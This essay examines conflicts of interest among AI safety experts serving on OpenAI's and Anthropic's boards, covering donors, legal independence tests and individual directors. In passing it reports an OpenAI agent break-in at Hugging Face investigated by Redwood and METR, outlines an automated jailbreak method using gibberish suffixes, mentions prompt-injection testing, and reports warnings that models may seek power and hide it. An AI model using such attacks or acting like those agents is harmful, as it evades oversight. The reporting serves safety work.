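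The size of the stake is also uncertain and has changed a great deal. Forbes valued it at $500 million in November 2025 and later estimated that it was at most 0.8% of the company, which would be worth $12 billion at the offer price. In late 2025 the couple had about $21 billion elsewhere, roughly half of it in Good Ventures, so the stake was about 2% of what they had to give. If the upper estimate is right and their other wealth has not changed, it is now over a third. A grantee could reasonably have dismissed the connection as trivial a year ago, but might need to reconsider now.

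Moving the shares to the nonprofit was a real improvement because it removed the couple's own profit, but it left a different financial interest. If Anthropic's shares rise in value, the nonprofit has more to give away, and organisations that hope for its money may benefit. A safety researcher on Anthropic's board could own no shares and still know that delaying a release might shrink the budget of the donor that funds her team.

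Some organisations get a very large part of their budget from one donor. In November 2025, Coefficient awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. Redwood had about ten technical staff in the 2025 count, so the grant would last more than three years even if each cost $1 million a year, including computing. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. A board candidate from Redwood would have a career that one donor largely made possible, although nobody has shown that the donor tells Redwood what to conclude.

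Funders and developers also have personal connections. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy with the couple and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that by February 2025 he had joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. The OpenAI Foundation has since hired one of Berger's colleagues to lead its work on using AI against disease. Such moves are normal in a small field, but they mean a grantee who annoys a developer may also annoy someone her funder knows well.

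Tallinn's position differs from Moskovitz's. He led Anthropic's first investment round and has described his general policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He has argued that refusing to invest would change little because leading AI founders can raise money without him, while his gains pay for research that someone ought to do. Grants from a fund that distributes much of his giving rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Before the listing, he said that stakes he could not easily sell were a big constraint on his giving, which suggests he still held much of his Anthropic stock. The size of his current holding doesn't seem to be public.

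Not everyone accepted this reasoning. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, was unusual in declining a chance to invest in Anthropic, which is now worth over a trillion dollars. He declined because he did not want to signal approval of the company's plans and worried that owning a stake would bias what he thought and said about it.

A board can trace these grants more easily than shares. Coefficient publishes many of its grants, and researchers often acknowledge funders in their papers. But American charities generally don't have to name their donors publicly. A donor can also give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that passes the money on, sometimes without the donor's name.

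### Money and access from the developers

Developers also fund outside safety research. In December 2023 OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in grants for research on controlling very capable AI. Two months earlier, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had started a joint AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million, with contributions from Schmidt, Tallinn and others. These sums are small next to Redwood's single grant from Coefficient, but they reach university laboratories, where $500,000 might pay two doctoral students for most of their degrees.

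Anthropic has since announced much larger gifts, though mostly for subjects other than safety. In June 2026 it said it would give $200 million towards an economic framework for workers displaced by AI, starting with research into the problems, according to Fortune (2026). A critic quoted in the same article thought governments should do their own research on AI's benefits and harms. The same argument applies to safety, but government funding is not always separate from developers' money. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million, with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among the backers.

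The wealth of founders and staff may soon matter more than company grants. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and that its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of theirs, worth $112 billion at the offer price. One-thousandth of the founders' pledge, spent on safety research each year, would pay for three grants the size of Redwood's. The company also matches its 5,300 employees' gifts of shares with more shares. A safety nonprofit that accepted such shares directly would be an Anthropic shareholder until it could sell them.

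Employees' donations could influence nonprofits without anyone giving instructions. Employees of one company read the same news, know the same people and profit from the same share price. If they prefer charities that sound sensible to them, organisations that call for the company to shut down will tend to receive less. Employees' opinions vary, and some staff at drug companies give to groups that criticise drug companies. But if employees' preferences lean the same way on average, a nonprofit's director will see which kind of work is easier to fund.

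The problem is more direct at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, and making society resilient to AI is one of its main areas. The Foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares. A grantee who joined its Safety and Security Committee would help oversee the company while the board she sat on paid for her research. She might also have to consider delaying a product whose success funds the next round of grants.

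Some organisations refuse money from developers but accept other valuable help. METR says that it takes no funding from AI companies, but they give it substantial free use of their models, which it needs to do its work. Evaluators can seek grants elsewhere, but only OpenAI can provide an unreleased OpenAI model, so an evaluator might hesitate to offend a developer that has never paid it. Donated computing power can create a similar tie. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, and his wife donate it to scientists and universities, and Nvidia signed the accord.

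Commercial testers have contracts as well. A company that sells safety tests wants to be hired again, so it has a reason to avoid conclusions that would embarrass the client. It also has a reason to be strict, because a reputation for missing dangers would put off other clients. Which reason is stronger probably depends on how many clients it has. A firm with 20 developers as clients could afford to lose one, but there are fewer than 20 frontier developers, and a firm that earned 40% of its revenue from one of them would find it unusually hard to tell that developer to stop a launch. Published test reports usually name the evaluator, so a board can find the relationship, but they seldom give the fee.

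The accord will create more of these contracts. Amodei has also proposed "embedded evaluators", outsiders with almost as much access as employees. They would learn far more than someone reading a finished report, but they would also work alongside the developer's staff every day, and after a year or two a board might reasonably doubt their independence.

### Ties to a rival

A tie to a competitor can make a director too harsh. A researcher with $85 million of Anthropic stock who joined OpenAI's safety committee would have a financial reason to delay OpenAI's models. She might demand another month of tests in good faith, but neither she nor her colleagues could be sure the stock hadn't influenced her. If OpenAI's managers suspected her, they might dismiss a correct warning.

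The investigators of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had connections that could suggest bias in either direction. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to examine what had happened. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked with two METR researchers at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood's main known funder works with a couple who put money into Anthropic and fell out with OpenAI's leaders, so a suspicious reader could say that Redwood had a motive to be hard on OpenAI. Another could say that the investigators had a motive to be gentle, because OpenAI chose them and controlled their access. Neither argument shows that anything in the report was wrong.

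In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, made the opposite charge about METR and Anthropic. He alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund METR through Good Ventures and Coefficient, and that METR reviews Anthropic's models too kindly as a result. Protos reported the claim without checking whether it was true. Berger's statement that the shares didn't go to Coefficient weakens the claim about funding, though money can move between charities later. Tracing the money would establish only a possible motive, so Bass would also need to show that METR reviewed Anthropic's models more kindly than similar models from OpenAI or Google.

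Moskovitz has publicly taken the opposite position from the one the Anthropic stake alone would suggest. On the day the company listed, when the nonprofit stood to gain billions, he said that Anthropic and every other frontier developer should slow down. He no longer profits personally, though, and calling for a slowdown is easier than voting for one.

### Whether several funders make a researcher freer

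A researcher with one funder has to worry about what that funder thinks, but supporters of the present system argue that she is much freer with several funders whose interests conflict. If an investor in Anthropic, an investor in OpenAI, a government and a university each pay a quarter of her budget, she can offend any one of them and keep three-quarters of it. Effective altruists, who favour evidence-based giving and supply much of the field's money, have reportedly learned not to rely on one donor. Safety research lost a large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, in 2022 when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had invested $500 million in Anthropic, collapsed.

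The reply works only if the funders' wealth doesn't depend on the same assets. Suppose each of four funders has a one in ten chance of withdrawing in a given year. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance that all four withdraw is one in 10,000. If all four hold their wealth in AI shares, and there is a one in ten chance of a crash that would force them all to withdraw, that chance rises to at least one in ten. TNW argues that safety research is moving towards the second situation, because the expected wave of new donations comes from Anthropic and OpenAI shares. On this view, a slump would cut funding for checking AI companies just as the need for checks grew.

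Tallinn has argued nearly the opposite. He thinks his money is needed more if AI progresses faster, which is also when his AI investments should be worth more. Which of them is right depends on why prices fall. If AI has stopped improving, safety researchers may need less money, and Tallinn's approach works well. If a dangerous accident has frightened investors, researchers will need more money when their donors have less. TNW's worry applies to the second case, which a director might reasonably care about more.

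Rivalry between funders also protects a researcher much less when she questions the whole industry than when she compares one developer with another. An investor in OpenAI may welcome a report that embarrasses Anthropic, and vice versa, so a researcher with both kinds of funder can probably criticise either company. But if she finds a flaw in a safeguard that every developer uses, and the right response is for all of them to stop releasing models for six months, both investors would lose.

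A researcher funded by four AI investors is somewhat freer than a researcher funded by one, and replacing one of the four with a funder who owns no AI shares would probably help more than adding a fifth investor. Universities and governments can provide such funding, though a government that wants its companies to win a technological race may be reluctant to fund research that could justify slowing them down.

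### A shared outlook

The argument about outlook usually starts with effective altruism. The movement grew out of attempts to work out which charities do the most good, and many of its members came to think that advanced AI might kill everyone. It has close historical links to both the developers and their critics. Kaplan recalls that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, spent an early car journey as doctoral students discussing which causes could do the most good. Coefficient's founders and early staff were sympathetic to the movement, and Coefficient still funds many effective altruist organisations.

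People who see membership as a conflict of interest are mostly concerned about the community that comes with the ideas, whose members may share funders, employers, conferences and friends. A director from that community who accused a developer of recklessness could be accusing people she expects to keep meeting for the rest of her career. Even without any threat, she might find their explanations easier to believe than an outsider would. The members of a committee drawn entirely from that community could all miss the same things.

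The opposing case is also strong. Believing that AI is dangerous is not a financial interest. People who take the danger seriously often chose to study it before it was fashionable, so excluding them would remove much of the expertise the board is looking for. Members of the movement disagree about the developers. Moskovitz wants Anthropic to slow down, Tallinn invests and gives away the proceeds, and others would like every frontier developer to stop. Many people in the field reject the label. Tuna prefers to emphasise the ideas, and Berger told Smith that the name has "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from elsewhere.

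A board would learn more by asking a candidate who pays her, who her close friends at the developer are, and when she last disagreed with them in public than by asking whether she is an effective altruist. An effective altruist may have no connection with anyone at the company, while a candidate who truthfully says she isn't one may still owe her salary to Coefficient. The answers would replace much of the vague worry about her outlook with specific ties that the board can weigh. She may still tend to see the evidence in a certain way, and the board can guard against that by choosing its other safety expert from another field, perhaps computer security or the testing of aircraft software.

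## What the legal tests of independence catch and miss

Several tests in American law bear on whether a director is independent, but lawmakers, judges and stock exchanges devised them for other problems, such as managers who overpay themselves and competitors who share a director. The tests work poorly for safety experts, because a former employee can pass them all while owning $50 million of a developer's stock, and a critic who left the company two years ago can fail despite owning none.

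### Stock exchange rules

A listed company must follow its exchange's rules about directors. Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord are now listed or have a listed parent. Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia have traded on Nasdaq for years, and Anthropic joined them on 19 November 2026. xAI belongs to SpaceX, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and SpaceX went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sixth, OpenAI, delayed its plans for a listing and sought private money instead, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026).

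The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq have similar rules. Under the manual that the NYSE (2026) publishes for listed companies, a director counts as independent only if the board decides that she has no material relationship with the company. Certain facts rule that decision out. Three of them matter most for safety experts:

- The company employed her at some point in the past three years, or a close relative was one of its executives in that time.
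- The company paid her or a close relative more than $120,000 in any twelve months of the past three years, not counting director's fees or deferred pay for earlier work.
- She works for another business, or a close relative is an executive there, and its dealings with the company in any of the past three financial years exceeded $1 million or 2% of its own revenue, whichever is greater.

The three years are a look-back period, the time during which a past tie still counts against a candidate.

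The exchange left share ownership off the list on purpose. It explains in its commentary that its concern is independence from management, so owning "even a significant amount of stock" does not by itself prevent a board from finding a director independent. This makes sense for the rule's original purpose, because a director with stock has a reason to stop managers from wasting shareholders' money. But managers and shareholders may both gain from releasing a dangerous model quickly, and a director with a large holding would gain with them.

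The same reasoning applies to investors' representatives. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, identifies Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, as the director whom Anthropic's preferred shareholders elected before the listing. Spark invested in Anthropic, but under exchange rules that stake alone would not stop the board from finding her independent.

The rules on family are looser than the list suggests. If a candidate's husband works for the developer but is not an executive, his salary, however large, does not count towards the $120,000 limit. Close friends, co-authors and former students do not count as family.

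The limit on business dealings rarely affects academics. If a university has revenue of $2 billion, a developer could buy $40 million of research from it in a year before its professors failed the test. Donations don't count towards the limit. A company must disclose large gifts to a charity if one of its independent directors is an executive there, but a professor is not normally an executive of her university. The limit applies only to a candidate's current employer, so someone who resigned from a testing company last week would pass, even if the developer was its biggest customer.

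The board still has to consider whether such ties amount to a material relationship, and the NYSE commentary lists consulting and charitable ties as possible examples. But the directors who make that judgement are the candidate's future colleagues and may have recruited her.

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, uses the same three-year period and $120,000 limit and also leaves out share ownership, but it is stricter about business dealings. A director is not independent if she is an executive, partner or controlling shareholder of an organisation that received more than $200,000 from the company, or more than 5% of the organisation's own revenue, whichever is greater. This includes payments to charities. The head of a non-profit with a $4 million budget could not be an independent director of Anthropic if it had given her organisation $300,000 last year. Under the NYSE's rules, Anthropic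 would not have to disclose the gift.

Some developers can avoid part of these rules. Both exchanges exempt a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company has more than half the votes for directors, from the requirement that most of the board be independent. Meta qualifies because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of its votes. Anthropic qualifies because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that this exemption allows Anthropic's president to sit on its nominating committee. The trust, which Anthropic created partly to protect its board from investors, therefore also exempts the company from rules meant to keep the board independent of managers.

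Federal rules forbid audit committee members to take any consulting or advisory fee from the company, even one far below the exchanges' general limit of $120,000. Neither exchange has an equivalent rule for safety committees. A safety committee member could earn $100,000 a year advising the managers whose evidence she reviews and stay within the fixed limits.

### Delaware courts

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware judges decide independence case by case, usually after a shareholder has sued. They presume that a director is independent unless the shareholder shows facts, such as a debt or a close friendship, that would make it hard for the director to decide the matter on its merits. Judges can consider ties that stock exchange rules don't list. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director of Zynga, a games company, because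 she and her husband owned a private aeroplane with the company's controlling shareholder.

The most important case on the independence of academic directors is *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in 2003. Oracle shareholders accused four directors of selling stock when they knew that the company's results would disappoint investors. One was the chief executive, Larry Ellison, who had sold nearly $900 million of shares. Oracle appointed a special committee of two directors to decide whether to pursue the claim. Both were Stanford professors, one of computer science and the other of law, who had joined the board after the sales. They interviewed 70 witnesses, wrote a report of more than 1,100 pages and concluded that the case should end.

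The judge, Leo Strine, would not let the two professors end the lawsuit, because they had not proved that they were independent of the accused directors. One of the four directors, Michael Boskin, was also a Stanford professor and had taught the law professor as a student. Another, Donald Lucas, was an alumnus who had given Stanford millions of dollars, personally and through a family foundation. Ellison's medical foundation had given Stanford nearly $10 million, and he had been discussing a scholarship programme that might have cost $170 million. Strine did not accuse either professor of dishonesty, and he accepted that both had tenure and neither depended on the donors for his salary. But he thought that loyalty to colleagues and to an institution could still influence a person deciding whether to accuse its donors of insider trading. The accused directors later won the case on the evidence.

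Suppose an AI developer's model causes a disaster and shareholders sue the directors for ignoring warnings. The board asks a computer scientist who has just joined it to decide whether the company should pursue the claim, because she can understand the safety evidence. If the company's founders have given large gifts to her university, a judge might refuse to let her end the case, even if none of the money reached her laboratory. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so many universities may soon have such donors.

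The Oracle case is a limited guide for academics, though, because Oracle's committee had to prove its own independence when it asked a court to dismiss a claim against fellow directors. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court stressed that directors in most disputes don't carry that burden. A year later, the Court of Chancery refused to treat a JPMorgan Chase director as dependent on the bank, which had donated to the museum she ran, because the shareholders had not explained how the gifts would influence her. A professor with similar links would probably count as independent in an ordinary lawsuit.

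Delaware made such challenges harder in March 2025, when it amended section 144 of its corporation law, which covers transactions in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a personal interest. If the board of a listed company decides that a director meets the exchange's criteria for independence, judges must now presume that she has no improper interest in a transaction to which she is not a party. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. Judges used to treat the exchange criteria as useful but not decisive. The amendment gives the criteria much more weight, so their omission of share ownership and ordinary friendships matters more.

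The section's definition of a material interest also leaves out benefits that shareholders in general receive. If a release raised the share price by 10%, a director with $50 million of stock would gain $5 million, but every other shareholder would gain in the same way. A release is also not normally a transaction between the company and an insider. Judges usually defer to directors on ordinary business decisions, so a court would probably never examine her independence on the decision the board had recruited her to help make.

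### Competitors who share a director

Exchange rules and Delaware law mostly concern a director's ties to her own company or to people with a stake in its decisions. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 federal antitrust law, deals with ties to competitors. It forbids anyone to be a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time if each has capital, surplus and undivided profits totaling more than a threshold, now a little over $50 million. The government does not have to show that the overlap caused harm. The Act makes exceptions for companies that compete in only a small part of their business, but OpenAI and Anthropic compete in nearly all of theirs.

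The Act defines an officer as someone the board elects or chooses. A chief scientist might qualify, but an ordinary researcher does not, so section 8 does not stop a researcher at one developer from becoming a director of its rival. Other antitrust rules could still apply if she passed plans or prices between the companies. Regulators might also object if her employer had sent her, because they treat a company as holding any seat its representative fills on a competitor's board.

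Courts have not settled how far the ban covers non-profits. It is unlikely to affect directors of a research charity, which does not compete with a developer. The OpenAI Foundation is a harder case because it controls a company that does compete. The Foundation is a corporation, but the ban's size test uses "undivided profits", which is an odd measure for a charity. A regulator would probably argue that one person could not sit on both the Foundation's board and Anthropic's, since the Foundation's directors choose who runs OpenAI Group.

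The ban may also cover observers, who have no vote but hear the same discussions as directors. The Act doesn't mention them, but in January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department said in a filing about Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the ban can extend to observers.

Commentators and litigants have linked section 8 to several changes around OpenAI's board. Reid Hoffman, an investor who was also a director of Microsoft, left OpenAI's board in March 2023, saying he wanted to avoid conflicts with his investments in companies that used OpenAI's technology. Musk later claimed in a lawsuit that Hoffman's two directorships had been an illegal interlock. In July 2024, while American and European regulators were examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on the board and Apple dropped a reported plan to take one. Microsoft said only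 that OpenAI's new board had made good progress and that Microsoft's role as an observer was no longer needed. None of these changes followed a ruling that anyone had broken the law, so antitrust may have been one reason among several.

Even a professor who took no pay from either developer and owned no shares in them could not serve on both boards.

### OpenAI's commitments to California and Delaware

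OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, so no exchange's rules apply to it. The main public requirements for its directors' independence come from its promises to the two attorneys general. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires most of the Group's directors to be independent. An independent director may not be an employee or manager, and the Group's board must be satisfied that no relationship or interest could compromise the director's judgement. The committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations must consist entirely of independent directors.

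This definition has no look-back period and no dollar limit. A strict board could use it to reject a candidate over a $50,000 consultancy or a block of shares, both of which an exchange would allow, while a lenient board could accept someone who stopped working for OpenAI last month. If the Group ever listed its shares, it would probably count as a controlled company, because the Foundation has the sole right to appoint its directors. The exchange would then not require an independent majority, but the memorandum still would.

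The memorandum defines independence only for the Group's board, not for the Foundation's board or its Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. The definition would not exclude a committee member who owned OpenAI shares or had left the company a week earlier, though the "robust" conflict-of-interest policies OpenAI promised for the whole enterprise might. A stock exchange's independence tests would also apply only to directors of the listed Group, not to those of the Foundation.

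To make the committee independent, the attorneys general relied mainly on keeping some people off the Group's board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of a coalition that had pressed for a fully separate charity, objected that the same people could still serve on both boards, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The agreements partly address her objection by requiring two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the Group's board.

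The two states worded this promise differently. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that within a year the Foundation must have at least two directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the Group's board. Christiano seems to meet that condition, since the OpenAI Foundation says he will only observe the Group's board. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current" Foundation director besides the chair. If "current" means serving when OpenAI signed in October 2025, Christiano does not count, because he joined eleven months later. On that reading, OpenAI had to move an existing director off the Group's board as well.

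A director who serves only the Foundation owes no duty to the Group's shareholders, which removes one source of divided loyalty. She may still have conflicts of interest from her own shares, past employment or grants.

### Four invented candidates

The differences are easier to see with particular people. Suppose that a listed Delaware developer is considering four safety experts for its board, and that it has also adopted the definition in OpenAI's memorandum:

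- The professor runs a small start-up that tests models. It earns $2 million a year, of which $900,000 comes from the developer.
- The former researcher left the developer four years ago and still owns $50 million of its shares.
- The charity head runs a non-profit that gets 60% of its $10 million budget from an early investor in a rival developer.
- The rival's researcher works on a competing developer's safety team but is not an officer there.

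The results for the exchanges cover only their fixed limits, since a board could still find some other material relationship.

| Candidate | Exchange limits | Delaware courts | Clayton Act, section 8 | OpenAI's memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | NYSE: passes. Nasdaq: fails | Fails on her start-up's contract; other decisions depend on how much the income matters to her | Passes, because the start-up does not compete with the developer | Probably fails |
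| Former researcher | Passes | Probably passes | Passes | Depends on the board |
| Charity head | Passes | Passes in most disputes, but not clearly in one with the rival | Passes | Depends on the board |
| Rival's researcher | Passes, unless the two companies do a lot of business | Uncertain, because she has duties to both companies | Passes, unless the rival sent her | Probably fails |

The professor passes the NYSE test because its limit never falls below $1 million, however small the other business is. Yet her start-up gets 45% of its revenue from the developer and might not survive losing the contract. Nasdaq's limit for a business of that size is $200,000, so she fails that test by a wide margin. Nasdaq's result looks right for a vote on whether to rehire her company, but less obviously right for the board as a whole, since someone who tests several developers' models every month may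 know more about current methods than anyone else the board could find.

A sceptic would object to the former researcher's shares more than to her old job. Four years is a reasonable gap, and Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, would also be outside a three-year look-back. But delaying a release could reduce the value of her shares by more than a director's annual pay, and neither the exchanges' rules nor section 144 would count that against her. Anthropic says its trustees are "compensated only for their time and service", so she would have to give up her stock to become one, but she could keep it and be one of the directors they elect.

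The charity head meets the exchange limits because they cover only money from the developer. On Nasdaq, a $600,000 gift from the developer would disqualify her, but the $6 million she receives each year from the rival's investor does not count. A sceptic would worry that the larger sum could make her too hard on the developer.

The rival's researcher shows how little these tests were designed for this purpose. Her salary, and probably much of her wealth, depend on a company that would benefit if the developer delayed its next model. Yet she is independent of the developer's managers, which is what the exchanges' rules test, and she is too junior for section 8 to apply. She would probably never take the seat, because her employment contract would forbid it and no sensible developer would show her its board papers. The memorandum's broader wording works better here, because any honest board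 applying it would have to conclude that her job could compromise her judgement.

The fixed limits also exclude people a developer ought to want as directors. Suppose another researcher resigned two years ago because she thought the company was releasing models too quickly. She sold all her shares, gave the money away and has criticised the company in public ever since. She fails both exchanges' tests because she was an employee within the past three years, and the board cannot make an exception. She will pass in another year, but her knowledge of how the company tests its models will be three years old.

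## Who has served at OpenAI and Anthropic

Only two people who have done technical safety research appear to have overseen OpenAI or Anthropic without working there at the time. Zico Kolter has overseen OpenAI, and Paul Christiano has overseen both companies. The other outside directors and trustees came mostly from philanthropy, policy and business, and several had close ties to a developer or to its early funders.

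### OpenAI before November 2023

Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, which he then ran, made its grant to OpenAI. He had thought hard about which AI risks deserved funding, but his background was in investment analysis and he had done no technical research on AI. Open Philanthropy disclosed when it made the grant that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. He left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis started Anthropic.

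Neither Helen Toner, who joined the board that year, nor Tasha McCauley, a director since 2018, had done technical work on AI safety. Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had launched with a $55 million grant, and she had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. McCauley had run a company that made 3D models of cities and had sat on the UK board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

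Toner and McCauley were both linked to Anthropic through Jason Matheny, one of its founding trustees. He had founded the Georgetown centre where Toner worked, and by 2023 he ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute where McCauley had a part-time post. Reuters reported that after the board dismissed Sam Altman, it asked Dario Amodei about replacing him and merging the two companies, and that Amodei declined. This is weak evidence that anyone acted on Anthropic's behalf, since a board that needs a new chief executive will naturally call the few people who could do the job. But the links made it easy for critics to blame the dismissal on a movement or a rival.

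Fan and Nguyen list the other directors at the time as Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever and Brockman could judge technical evidence better than their colleagues, but both were OpenAI executives. Toner later said on a podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had more than once given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal found that a breakdown of trust had caused it, not concerns about product safety. An outside expert might have noticed the inaccuracies sooner, but only if she had a source of information about those processes other than Altman.

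Three directors left OpenAI's board in 2023, and the New York Times reported that the remaining directors vetted four candidates for one seat but could not agree on any of them. The newspaper also reported that Altman had complained to Toner about a paper she had co-written, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and that senior leaders then discussed removing her from the board. A safety expert considering a seat that year would have had good reason to wonder how much criticism the company would accept from a director.

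Technical knowledge of safety did not seem to be a priority for the new board either. According to Fan and Nguyen, the employees who threatened to leave asked for two new independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Will Hurd, a former congressman. The new board consisted of Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Over the next seven months it added Altman and four outsiders, none of them a safety researcher.

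### Zico Kolter

Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, nine months after the crisis. He heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI (2024) described him as "an invaluable technical director for our governance". His early research was on robustness, which includes building models whose answers provably stay the same when someone slightly changes the input.

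In 2023 his team automated the search for text that defeats a chatbot's safeguards. The researchers started with models whose internal workings they could inspect. Their program added a string of characters to a harmful request, replaced one piece of the string at a time, and kept the changes that made the model more likely to begin a helpful answer. The resulting strings looked like gibberish, but many also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. That experience would help him question a result like the 300 failed attacks in the hypothetical release decision.

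Kolter also has commercial ties. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* lists a past job as chief data scientist at C3.ai, a software company, and current roles at the engineering firm Bosch and at Gray Swan, a start-up that tests and protects AI models. The university and OpenAI both called him Gray Swan's chief technical adviser. Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, a conference speaker biography, adds that he co-founded the company. Founders usually own a substantial part of their companies, so he probably has a larger financial interest in Gray Swan than the title of adviser suggests.

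Gray Swan has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. In early 2025 OpenAI published results from tests of its o3-mini model on Gray Swan's platform, where members of the public try to break models. Later that year Anthropic published results from a test that Gray Swan developed and ran, which measured how often hidden instructions could trick Claude Opus 4.5 and competing models. Neither developer published a fee with the results.

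The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) therefore has an interest in Gray Swan, whose findings may appear in the papers his committee reads. He might trust those findings too readily, or hesitate to anger a Gray Swan customer. Gray Swan's work with Anthropic also ties him indirectly to a rival. OpenAI disclosed his Gray Swan role when it appointed him, but did not explain what he would do if the committee had to weigh Gray Swan's evidence.

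Kolter told O'Brien that he attended OpenAI's launch party in 2015. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, still said Kolter had the right sort of background. Calvin described himself as "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. He had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI's choice, since the company had sent a subpoena to his home during its legal fight with Elon Musk.

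In late 2025 the other members of the SSC were D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Nakasone is a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Seligman is a lawyer and former Sony executive. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service sells access to models from OpenAI and its competitors. The committee had one safety expert and one member with deep experience of computer security, and nobody else who could check Kolter's reading of a test for sabotage or deception.

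### Paul Christiano

Christiano filled that gap in September 2026. From 2017 to 2021, he led alignment research at OpenAI, working on how to make models pursue the goals people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team tested GPT-4 before its release and later became METR. He was also a founding trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but left in 2024 to work on model testing for the US government.

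Reports of his new position differ. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had joined the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a director of the Foundation but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, also describes him as an observer. The Foundation's account is presumably correct, since the Foundation appoints the company's directors. As an observer, he cannot vote to dismiss the company's chief executive, but as a director of the Foundation he can vote on who sits on the company's board.

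He also kept his government job as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models. According to a footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself in that role from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

This recusal restricts his work for the government but not his work for OpenAI. It covers evaluations of every developer's models, not only OpenAI's, which is sensible because a harsh finding about Anthropic could help OpenAI. But it means that CAISI can no longer use one of its most experienced people for the work he knows best. His appointment gave OpenAI an expert director but reduced the government's ability to test models, and a board filling its own seat has little reason to consider that loss.

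The footnote leaves some situations unclear. If CAISI drafts advice on how every developer should check its models for sabotage, Christiano could reasonably treat this as an OpenAI-related matter, because OpenAI would have to follow the advice, or as a general matter on which he can help. He may also remember confidential results from rivals' models that he saw before September 2026. The footnote does not cover how he may use this knowledge at OpenAI, though the government's ordinary rules on confidential information presumably still bind him.

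Neither Axios nor Raj reported any criticism of the double role, but it deserves some because OpenAI gains a director who knows how government testers think while he still works alongside them. Earlier objections to Christiano were about his outlook. In 2024, before the government appointed him, VentureBeat reported that some staff at CAISI's parent agency were threatening to resign over his expected appointment there because they thought his association with effective altruism could compromise its objectivity.

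Christiano's statement on joining OpenAI suggests that he did not take the seat to reassure the public. He put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. Together they imply an average risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years. He thought that automated AI research could speed up progress very rapidly, and that current training methods could teach models to seek power and hide what they had done. He wanted developers to share evidence about these risks and slow down if necessary.

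Christiano also wrote that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. The headline of Raj's article singles out OpenAI, but Christiano's warning was about the whole industry. Publishing this warning as he joined shows some independence, but he had not yet had to vote on a release or keep committee matters confidential. He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously his new colleagues took the risks. He may be right about them, but he had only just started working with them.

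It isn't public whether he still has a financial interest in OpenAI from his years there. Anthropic's trustees cannot hold its shares, so he presumably had none while he was a trustee. A clear statement about whether he has a financial interest in OpenAI would answer the most obvious doubt about his independence.

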